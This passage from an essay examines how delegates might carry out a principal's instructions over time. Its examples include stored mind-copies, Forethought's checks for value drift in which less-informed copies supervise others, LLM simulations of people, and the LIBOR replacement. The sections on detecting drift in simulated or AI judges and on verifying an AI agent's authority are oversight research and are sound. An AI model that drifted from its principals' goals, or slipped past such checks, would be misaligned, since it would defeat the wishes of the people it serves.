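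A simulated mind can change its goals as it learns, even if the computer running it works correctly. This is harder to prevent than data corruption. If a computer keeps several copies of a file and each is damaged independently, the chance that most of them go wrong in the same place falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

The essay therefore proposes to leave the stored mind switched off until an unclear case comes up. The delegates then start a fresh copy, tell it what it needs to know and ask for a judgment. The fresh copy has had no time to change, whereas a judge who had sat continuously for eighty years might have changed in many ways. The delegates would still need to be sure they were consulting the right mind, which was also the problem with telling an agent to ask its programmers.

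Even a fresh copy has to learn about the case, and it may have to learn a great deal if the world has changed a lot. Forethought asks "what counts as drift and what counts as reacting appropriately to new information", but says only that the answer depends on the goal. The essay does, however, give three signs that a judge may have drifted and a way to check for each.

The clearest sign is a judgment that contradicts something the principal stated so plainly that any sensible listener would notice the contradiction. Copies of the judge with less information should be able to catch this.

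A less-informed copy may also object to what the better-informed judge wants after hearing a short, accurate summary of it. If the copy is confident that the judge has broken a rule the copy never wanted anyone to break, that suggests the judge has drifted. The delegates can let less-informed copies supervise and question the others. They can also use limited AI systems to search for accurate summaries that would make an uninformed copy object.

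Finally, the judgment may depend on the order in which the judge heard the arguments, or on something else the judge thinks should not matter. To check this, the delegates start many copies of the judge, give them the same evidence in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. The copies can also advise on what to tell further copies. Forethought expects this to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all.

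If the copies still disagree, or the uninformed ones always object, an institution that is afraid of drift can keep its judges away from whatever caused the trouble and choose a safe but suboptimal option. It can also avoid unnecessary new ideas and technologies. If it is powerful enough, it can stop everyone else from exploring them too, or halt technological and social change so that no unforeseen case arises. The essay presents these measures as things an institution could do, and expresses the hope that few would refuse to let their values develop.

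An executor cannot prevent the changes that make a dead person's instructions out of date. The managers of Mullanphy's fund in St. Louis could not have stopped Congress from restricting immigration or Ford from making cars. They could have refused to consider motorists, but that would also have been a decision about the money, because motorists would have received none of it.

Franklin's gift for the Schuylkill River shows how hard it is to tell learning from drift. A copy of him stored when he signed his will would have defended the gift. Franklin cancelled it once he learned that the work was probably years away, and a better-informed copy might have done the same. The stored copy might have objected, although Franklin had only learned something new. Forethought's test allows for such cases because it counts only objections about rules that the principal never wanted broken. But few people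 sort their wishes into unbreakable rules and mere preferences.

### A judge from 1849 and a broken-down car

Suppose Bryan Mullanphy had stored a copy of himself in August 1849, when he left his money for poor travellers on their way to settle in the West. In 1934 an unemployed factory worker is driving from Ohio to California with his wife and two children. He has heard there is work picking fruit, and he hopes to stay if it lasts. Their car breaks down in St. Louis. They have four dollars, and the repair will cost thirty. The fund's managers start the copy and ask whether they may pay for the repair.

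The copy remembers steamboats, wagons and cholera, so it first has to learn what a car is. It then has to learn that poor families can own one, because in 1849 a private carriage was a sign of wealth. It also needs to know what thirty dollars will buy, whether anyone else would help the family, and that the journey to California now takes days instead of months, so a man can go for a season and come back. It should be told that little good farmland in the West is still open to settlers, since this may affect what it thinks "settle" means. If the managers want a rule for all motorists, it will need to know how many there are and what the fund can afford.

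Somebody has to select and arrange these facts. The managers could tell the copy that a father who has lost his work is taking his family west to start again, and they are stranded with four dollars and nowhere to sleep. Or they could tell it that a man with his own self-propelled carriage is going to pick fruit, may return to Ohio afterwards, and could sell the carriage to buy food. Both accounts are true, but the family in the first is very like the people Mullanphy saw in the streets in 1849, while the man in the second is more like the gold-seekers, whom the will excluded.

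Suppose the managers start 100 copies and give all of them both accounts, but in different orders. Of the 50 that hear about the hungry family first, 45 would pay, compared with 20 of the 50 that hear about the carriage first. The family wins the vote 65 to 35. If only 10 copies had heard about the family first and 90 had heard about the carriage first, the same proportions would have produced 9 and 36 votes for paying, and the family would have lost 45 to 55.

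So the result of the vote depends partly on how the managers divided up the copies. Forethought recommends majority votes for drift that is effectively random, but this difference is not. The managers learn more from the gap between 90 and 40 per cent, which shows that the answer depends on how they tell the story.

Some of the gap might close if the copies could ask questions. Unlike a written will, a copy can ask whether the man means to stay in California, and the managers can find out. But if the copies still disagree depending on what they heard first, there may have been nothing in Mullanphy's mind in 1849 that settled the matter. Copies of the old druid might also disagree about the aeroplane, depending on whether they first saw it flying or crashed. Their disagreement would count as a sign of drift under Forethought's check, even though no copy has departed from anything the druid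 had decided.

The check with an uninformed copy has a different weakness. If the managers accurately tell a fresh Mullanphy that they are giving his money to people with horseless carriages, he will probably object. They can explain that old cars are cheap, but then he is no longer uninformed. The check works better when he needs no explanation, for example if the managers have started paying people who have never left St. Louis.

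A copied person would also have interests of his own. Forethought warns that copies of one human brain could conflict because each would pursue its own happiness, and a revived Mullanphy might reasonably want his real estate for himself. Restarting a human mind to answer each question about an estate would also raise what the essay calls "severe ethical problems". An AI system trained on the principal's views might avoid some of these difficulties, but the delegates would need to know how accurately it represented him.

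### How well models predict a person's answers

Researchers can already test a weaker version of the idea, in which a language model reads what someone has said about themselves and predicts their other answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also filled in surveys and a personality test, and played economic games for real money. They repeated the tests two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person was.

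Early accounts of the study gave a score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this meant the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers, not that they got 85 per cent of the answers right. Park and his team have since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now give plain accuracy figures.

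| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Simulations based only on demographic facts matched the person 61 per cent of the time, but matched a generic simulation, given no information about anyone, 75 per cent of the time. Using the interview and survey answers together raised the match with the person to 73 per cent, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency. It also made the simulations more individual, lowering their match with the generic simulation to 64 per cent.

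A fairly small archive may be enough to simulate a person's answers. Removing 80 per cent of each interview at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But the full interviews stated the answer to only about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four more. For the other half, the model presumably had to rely on what it knew about people in general.

The results from the economic games, which tested how people treat others when money is at stake, are less encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a testator. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting choices was 0.29 with the fullest information and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 after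 two weeks. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is involved.

Other researchers have built "digital twins", models of particular people, from questionnaires alone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the Twin-2K-500 data set, in which 2,058 Americans answered questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences in four rounds. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from these answers were right 71.7 per cent of the time, about 88 per cent as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. The paper adds that such scores do not show how often a researcher could safely use the twin instead of asking the person, which is what a delegate would most like to know.

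The results were much worse in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared people with digital twins based on more than 500 of each person's earlier answers. The comparison used 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Their answers were only modestly more accurate than those the same model gave with no personal information.

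A model's predictions can be highly accurate but only weakly correlated with people's actual answers. If 80 out of 100 people would let their trustees sell the family house, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time, but it cannot identify any of the 20 who would refuse, and a delegate needs to know whether the principal was one of them.

Most people leave behind letters and messages rather than completed questionnaires. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality from people's own writing, and found that the predictions mostly stayed close to the population average or to the models' own defaults. GPT-4 did best, but its success was still limited. A model that stays near the average makes its largest errors about unusual people, so it would be least reliable for a testator with eccentric wishes.

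All these studies compare a model's answers with those living people give at roughly the time the model describes them. None uses someone's views from 1990 to predict what the same person thinks in 2026 about something that did not exist in 1990. That experiment should be possible with people who gave long interviews decades ago, and it would be much closer to Mullanphy's case. Commercial chatbots also differ in whether they will impersonate a dead user. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025), a preliminary audit, found that ChatGPT declined and Replika, a companion chatbot, agreed.

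### Asking a model what a legal word means

Instead of asking a model about the dead person, a delegate could ask it what a word in the instructions means. Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case that depended on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that such models can show how people normally use words because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

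*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that this assumes that one correct answer exists and that a capable model can supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption, but the first is a greater problem for split terms. If Boston's managers had asked a model what "Congregational" meant, one confident answer would have hidden the choice Knowlton had to make.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how reliably models answer such questions. They put 138 imaginary insurance disputes to 15 models, wording each dispute in nine ways. One wording asked whether the claimant was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the options to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was covered, or that he was not. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same verdict in all nine wordings.

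That result is slightly harsh, because one muddled reply to a double negative is enough to break the agreement. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. But fairly simple changes in wording mattered too. When the team asked a large Llama model whether it agreed that the claimant was *not* covered, rather than that he was, the share of claims it treated as covered changed by 44 percentage points.

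The models also differed from ordinary readers. GPT-4 did best. With the plainest wording, its answers could predict the majority opinion in 83 per cent of disputes, while always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's answers strongly favoured coverage.

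GPT-4 dates from 2023 and most of the other models were much smaller, so these error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A delegate can still use the method, because rewording a question is an easy way to check whether the answer depends on something that should not matter. Purushothama and colleagues also warn that people with an interest in the result could try different wordings until they get the answer they want. An heir would have an obvious reason to do so.

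### Models trained only on old text

Newsom wanted to know what a word means to ordinary people now, but a court reading an old will usually wants the meaning the word had when the testator signed. Telling a modern model to write like someone from the past does not produce convincing results, according to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). Further training on about 200 passages from the period, which cost $29.50, made a commercial model's style much closer to the originals, but such training does not remove the information about later events already in the model.

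Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They asked it and four similar models about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and added something true that was not in the question. A correct answer about an event after a model's cut-off date is a sign that later text leaked into its training data.

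| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The leaks look negligible, but most of these models contain so little knowledge that a leak would be hard to detect. Talkie, which contains the most, has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, according to Levine and colleagues. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports whose later volumes entered the training data because the catalogue gave the date of the first volume, 1882. They add that leaked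 social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts, which would be a concern for a delegate asking what "children" meant in 1946.

Teaching such a model to hold a conversation can also make it more modern. Levine's team used Claude to judge talkie's replies, and an earlier version of talkie spoke in lists after this training. Luo's team avoided the problem by taking all the replies in their training examples from documents written before 1913.

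Luo's team asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. For "train", "wheel", "traffic" and "gear", it gave meanings connected with railways or trade. For "coach", it described a horse-drawn vehicle, but with two wheels instead of the usual four. For "matches", it described matching things in competition and did not mention the kind people strike, which were common long before 1913. Luo and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration and note that a different prompt might produce a different sense. The model also learned from two centuries of writing at once, so someone interpreting a will of 1849 would have to give it the date and the surrounding sentence to get much help.

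*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more thorough test, with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Most questions specify a setting, because people living at the same time disagreed. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian might have answered in 1922. The correct answer credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers, taken from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

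When choosing a missing phrase or sentence, talkie gave the right one the highest probability 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for a model of the same size trained on modern web pages. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text did much worse than commercial ones, and Underwood and colleagues found none that was fully persuasive. This suggests that a delegate should give a period model several possible readings of an old phrase and compare the probabilities it assigns them, instead of asking it to explain the phrase.

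Even then, the answer would concern writers of that time, not Mullanphy himself. *Chronologic* also includes 62 questions that nobody at the time could have answered, to test whether a model expresses proper uncertainty or declines to answer. By that standard, a faithful model of 1849 should respond that it has no information about cars. The managers would have to explain cars to it, which would again require them to choose a summary.

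### Answering a question the principal never faced

Even a complete record of Mullanphy's opinions would include none about motorists. Any opinion a simulation produced about them would be new, so a relative could fairly object that the managers had invented an instruction and attributed it to him.

The objection is weak when the answer follows from something he clearly believed. If he wanted to help poor settlers who arrived by steamboat, he would almost certainly have helped the same people if they came by train. The objection is much stronger when copies or simulations of him give different answers depending on the wording of the question. In that case there may be no answer to discover, and choosing one is a new decision.

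Defenders can reply that courts already make such decisions with less information. The High Court was satisfied that Violet Hamblen-Thomas would have chosen her friend's daughter, although nobody had asked her. The Missouri judges worked out Mullanphy's main motive from one sentence, while Park and colleagues' interviews averaged 6,491 words from each participant. On this view, a simulation only has to be better than a judge's guess. That is a reasonable standard, but none of these experiments compares simulations with judges.

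Judges also work under limits that a simulation lacks. They have to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal, as both the city of St. Louis and Mullanphy's relatives could. They sometimes refuse to guess, as the Court of Appeal did in *Re Bailey*, and legal rules then determine who gets the money, with no claim that the testator would have agreed. A language model will usually produce an answer even without good evidence, and an answer in the dead person's style may convince the family more than it should.

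English judges can hear evidence of what a testator actually said only in limited cases. It is hard to see why a simulation's prediction should carry more weight than the testator's own words.

A simulation could still help a court or trustee look for evidence. They could compare its answer with that of a simulation given only the principal's age, occupation, town and date. If the answers matched, the principal's papers would have added nothing on that question. If they differed, and the difference remained after changes to the wording and order of the facts, someone could look for the letter or remark that explained it, and the judge could read it herself.

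## Writing instructions that can survive change

A principal who is still alive can write down what she means and what should happen if her words no longer fit the circumstances. Suppose a woman leaves £200,000 to train piano tuners at Northgate College. The college may close, or people may stop buying pianos. Lawyers have several ways to prepare for such changes, most of them old, and each handles some changes better than others.

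### Explaining the words

She could start by giving her reason, because the instruction to train tuners fits more than one. If she wants people with little money to learn a skilled trade, the trustees could train electricians once nobody needs tuners. If she wants the town's pianos kept in tune, they could pay a tuner from elsewhere to visit. A reason as broad as "to support music" would help them much less, because almost any musical spending would satisfy it. Giving two reasons without ranking them can also cause trouble, as the dispute over Franklin's fund in 1959 showed.

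She could add examples, saying for instance that harpsichord tuners count and piano salesmen do not. Borderline examples are the most useful, since nobody doubts the typical cases. But later readers may treat her list as complete, and courts often limit a general word to things like the examples beside it, so she should write that these are only examples. Even then, all her examples will come from her own time.

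She could tie family terms to their legal definitions on a fixed date. "My grandchildren, as English law defined the word on 1 December 2026" prevents later legislation from adding or removing anyone. This wording does not help with a case that the old law never considered, as the Longleat trustees found when a surrogate mother gave birth to the family's second son. She could instead adopt whatever definition is in force when the trustees pay, which makes sense if she trusts future lawmakers more than her own foresight. If she does neither, a judge may have to decide which definition applies.

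### Naming substitutes

The simplest protection against a closure is to name a successor, and a ranked list of several is safer. If three colleges each have a 40 per cent chance of closing their tuning courses within fifty years, and the closures are independent, the chance that all three courses close is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. But if the courses would all close for the same reason, such as a lack of pianos, the chance is closer to 40 per cent. A good list therefore includes something that could survive whatever ended the first choice, such as a course for violin repairers.

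She could also rank her conditions, which Franklin did not do. She could tell her trustees to give up the college first, then the county and then the piano, but never the requirement that students be poor.

The trustees also need to know when to move down the list, which is hard to judge when the decline is as gradual as the one in Boston. A clause could require a review if fewer than two qualified people apply in each of three years. It should count only years in which the trustees advertised the money. Otherwise they could create the shortage themselves, much as Mullanphy's managers did when they stopped meeting the trains.

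A clause can send the money somewhere else entirely if every substitute fails. American courts mostly respect such a clause, although section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code lets them override it in some older trusts. The clause also gives whoever would receive the money a reason to want the gift to fail. If that person is her nephew, he will be quick to point out that nobody plays the piano any more.

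An end date leaves less time for the world to change. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the American mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, told the trustees of his charitable fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932 and they finished in 1948, when many people who had worked with him could still advise them. Nobody who had worked with Franklin was alive to give such advice after 100 or 200 years. But with an end date, the money may run out while people still need it.

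### Leaving the decision to someone

In a discretionary trust, the trustees choose who receives money and when. The person who sets it up often adds a letter of wishes, a private letter explaining how she hopes they will choose. She can rewrite it whenever she likes without the formalities of a will, and she can use several pages to explain her reasons and discuss awkward cases. The trustees should consider the letter but must make their own decision, so they can depart from it if it goes out of date. For the same reason, she cannot rely on the letter for anything essential. Nor can a letter save a fixed gift in a will that has failed, because the executor has no discretion over the gift.

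She could also appoint a trust protector, someone other than the trustee. The trust document may let the protector replace the trustee, veto a payment or change the terms. A protector who knew her could decide whether violin repairers are close enough to piano tuners. The protector will also die eventually, so the document needs a way to choose a successor.

Another risk is that someone with a stake in the outcome may choose the protector. Zaven Minassian's trust allowed his widow to appoint a protector after he died. She appointed one during a lawsuit with his children, and he then amended the trust to support her side. In 2014 a Florida appeal court upheld the amendment because the trust allowed a protector to clear up ambiguities in line with Minassian's intentions. The protector may have been right about those intentions, but the children had good reason to doubt his independence.

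Trustees can sometimes change a trust's terms without a protector by decanting, which means using their power to pay money out for a beneficiary to move the assets into a new trust with better wording. New York passed the first American decanting statute in 1992, and most states now have one. Under a 2015 model law, trustees with wide discretion can change what existing beneficiaries receive, while those with narrower discretion can mostly change only administrative terms.

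Decanting works well for an outdated investment rule or a clumsy procedure. It is less useful for a word like "grandchildren", because trustees generally cannot use it to add someone who was never a beneficiary. If it is unclear whether the word includes an adopted child, the trustees still have to find out what it meant before they can write a clearer one.

### The end of LIBOR

Old trusts usually fail one at a time, so it is hard to compare how well different wordings worked. In 2023, trillions of dollars of contracts almost simultaneously lost an interest rate they referred to, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR). LIBOR estimated what a large bank would pay to borrow from another without collateral. Each working day, a panel of banks submitted figures, and the publisher discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. A lender could charge, say, "three-month LIBOR plus 2 per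 cent", and the interest would follow the market.

After the financial crisis of 2007, investigators found that some banks had manipulated their figures. Banks had also largely stopped borrowing from each other in this way, which left few real loans to estimate from. The panel for US dollars ended on 30 June 2023.

LIBOR had already changed in meaning while keeping its name. According to Flaux and Foxton (2024), in *Standard Chartered Plc v Guaranty Nominees Limited and Ors*, the publisher originally asked panel banks what rate one prime bank would charge another, but from 1998 it asked each bank what rate it could borrow at itself. In 2016 the definition expanded to include unsecured lending between banks and non-financial companies. After the dollar panel closed, the British regulator made the publisher keep publishing LIBOR for another fifteen months, using "synthetic" figures calculated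 from a different rate. The regulator thought these figures were a fair approximation, but acknowledged that they did not represent the market LIBOR was meant to measure.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had set up a committee of private firms, the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, to plan the change. In its closing report, ARRC (2023) estimated that about $200 trillion of contracts had used dollar LIBOR. Most of these contracts had substitutes that would work if LIBOR was unavailable for a few days, but not if it ended permanently.

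| Contract | Usual substitute | Likely effect if LIBOR ended |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate derivative | The average of quotes from banks | No agreed rate if fewer than two banks replied |
| Business loan | Bank quotes, then the prime rate or something close to it | A rate well above LIBOR |
| Floating-rate note | Bank quotes, then the last published LIBOR | A fixed rate until the note matured |
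| Adjustable-rate mortgage | A rate chosen by whoever held the loan | A usable rate, but doubt about whether to adjust the margin |

The first step in three of these four was to ask banks for quotes, which depended on the same shrinking market as LIBOR. The three tuning courses had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

The parties also found it hard to agree on new wording. Many notes and shared loans required every lender or noteholder to consent. Standard Chartered, a British bank, needed only a 75 per cent vote to change the dividend on $750 million of its shares, but got 67 per cent. A power to amend is of little use if the people who hold it disagree or do not vote.

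### What Congress supplied

Congress passed the LIBOR Act in March 2022. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Fed Clears Hurdle for Up to $16 Trillion in Legacy Libor Deals* (December 2022) gave the scale of the remaining problem. The Act, now in the U.S. Code (2022), required courts and lenders to ignore any substitute for LIBOR that required a poll of banks or relied on an old LIBOR value. The outcome then depended on the terms left in the contract.

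If the contract still named a specific substitute, such as the prime rate, that substitute applied. If nothing usable remained and nobody had the power to choose, a new rate selected by the Federal Reserve replaced LIBOR. If someone did have that power, as with many mortgages, they could choose the Federal Reserve's rate and be protected from lawsuits over the choice. If they chose nothing by the deadline, the Federal Reserve's rate applied anyway.

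That last arrangement would also suit a trust protector, who could use judgment but could not block everything by doing nothing. In its detailed rule in the Federal Register (2023), the Federal Reserve also let people choose in advance if their power to choose would otherwise have begun only when LIBOR became unavailable. Without that provision, they would all have had to wait until the day of the change.

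The new rate was based on SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US government bonds as security. SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR because the lender takes almost no risk. The Act therefore added a fixed amount for each loan period, from 0.00644 percentage points for overnight LIBOR to 0.26161 for three months and 0.71513 for twelve months. An industry association had based these amounts on the median difference between the two rates over five years.

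Suppose a company owes $1 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2 per cent, and the three-month SOFR rate is 5 per cent. The new interest rate is 5 + 0.26161 + 2, or 7.26161 per cent a year. Dollar loans commonly count a year as 360 days, so for a 90-day period the company pays

$1,000,000 × 0.0726161 × 90/360 = $18,154.

About $654 of this comes from the fixed addition. If LIBOR had still existed and stood at 5.4 per cent that day, the payment would have been $18,500, so the company saves $346. At 5.1 per cent, the payment would have been $17,750, so the company pays $404 more. The fixed addition is meant to keep payments close to what they would have been under LIBOR over many years, not to match each one.

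LIBOR also rose compared with safer rates when lenders worried that banks might fail, which a constant of 0.26161 cannot do. A bank that lent at LIBOR therefore had some protection when its own borrowing became more expensive, and the new rate gives it less. The committee had considered other rates based on unsecured lending but found that they shared LIBOR's weaknesses. It reasonably chose to keep the old rate's usual level and give up its sensitivity to banks' credit.

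### When a bad substitute works

The Act did not protect people from a clear but unwelcome substitute. PennyMac, an American property investment trust, issued two sets of shares in 2017. They were to pay fixed dividends of 8.125 and 8 per cent until 2024, and then LIBOR plus a margin. If LIBOR was unavailable, PennyMac had to ask banks for quotes, then use LIBOR from the previous dividend period. If there was no such period, it had to keep the previous dividend rate. LIBOR ended a year before the switch, so PennyMac announced that the fixed rates would continue permanently.

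Roberto Verthelyi, a shareholder, sued. He calculated that SOFR-based rates would have been about 11.19 and 11.35 per cent for the two sets of shares in March 2024. Holders of the first set received $81.25 a year, instead of about $112, for every $1,000 on which PennyMac calculated dividends. In *Verthelyi v. PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust*, decided in August 2026, Bress (2026) held that a fixed rate could count as a replacement because the Act's definition included any "interest rate or dividend rate". He sent the case back to the trial court for any other arguments under the Act. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Ninth Circuit rules fixed dividend rate can serve as LIBOR Act benchmark* (2026), the appeal court also held that the Act prevented Verthelyi from using state law to demand SOFR.

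The Act cancelled PennyMac's first two substitutes. The shareholders would have received a floating rate if the charter had not contained a third, so that last clause left them worse off. A principal naming a last resort should therefore ask what the law would do without it. If a court would probably find a similar charity, she may prefer to take that chance rather than name a distant cousin just to complete the list.

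Standard Chartered's investors had the opposite experience. The last substitute rate in the bank's terms was the "three month US dollar LIBOR in effect" shortly before each dividend period. After losing the vote, the bank argued that "in effect" meant "effectively", so it could use any rate that had replaced LIBOR. Flaux and Foxton rejected this because the phrase plainly meant "in force". They also drew on earlier cases in which judges had looked to the purpose of a long contract after an unforeseen change, and called this "a form of contractual cy-près". Some investors wanted the bank to buy back its shares, which had cost $100,000 each. According to Linklaters' *Easy fix for ‘Tough Legacy’ LIBOR*, the court instead found an implied term requiring the bank to use a reasonable alternative, and settled on a SOFR rate plus 0.26161 per cent.

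The earlier cases distinguished between what the parties had agreed and the method for calculating it. In one, the parties had agreed on a sale at a fair price, but their method of appointing valuers had failed, so the court worked out the price itself. A testator can make the same distinction in advance by writing, for example, that training poor students is essential and Northgate College is only the means. Such wording might have greatly narrowed the dispute between Kimbrough's heirs and Washington University.

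### Narrow terms and broad purposes

An instruction with broad wording can be followed for longer as things change, but the delegate has more freedom to act on their own views. The woman with £200,000 could word her instructions as narrowly or as broadly as she likes.

| Wording | When it goes empty | What the trustees decide |
|---|---|---|
| Train piano tuners at Northgate College | When the course closes | Which students to support |
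| Train people in the county to maintain musical instruments | When the county has no suitable courses or students | Which instruments, courses and students |
| Support music in the county | Almost never | Nearly everything, from choir robes to a recording studio |

She could use all three in order, starting with the first and letting the trustees move to the second, and later the third, if the earlier wording stops working. This limits the trustees' freedom for as long as possible, but they will still have to decide when a description has failed. Trustees who would rather build a recording studio may decide that too soon, which is another reason to write a definite test.

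The LIBOR committee also came to prefer specific substitutes. At first it gave lenders the option of agreeing on a new rate later, but in 2020 it recommended only clauses that named one in advance. Its model for replacing SOFR relies first on a trusted chooser and then on fixed choices. The first substitute is whatever rate the Federal Reserve or its committee recommends, followed by a particular overnight bank rate and then the Federal Reserve's own target rate. The committee advised against giving the job of choosing to a public body that has not agreed to do it. The same advice applies to naming a bishop or a professor as a future protector.

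Bankers replacing LIBOR with SOFR had an easier task than most testators, because they could calculate the median difference between the two rates. No similar calculation shows whether a violin repairer is a good substitute for a piano tuner. A testator has to explain how to judge a substitute by giving her reasons and ranking her conditions, and she can still rank them wrongly.

### Checking an AI agent's authority when it acts

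An AI agent could carry out instructions like these for years without anyone reviewing them. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp propose that systems check an agent's authority every time it acts, not only when someone grants it. The check would include whether the principal can still confirm or withdraw the instruction. The draft's five categories for the principal's condition run from normal to permanently incapacitated. They do not include death, but in the last category an appointed person takes over, guided by the principal's earlier wishes. If an agent were paying the tuning students, such a check could detect that the trustees had withdrawn its permission or that the end date had passed. It could not detect that Northgate now used the name "piano tuning" for a course in music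 software, because the payment would still match the instruction. Bucci and colleagues recognise that a valid instruction can pass every check and still defeat what the person wanted. They want systems to record an instruction's purpose along with the permission, but note that there is no standard way to do this. Even with such a record, someone would have to decide whether the software course served that purpose.
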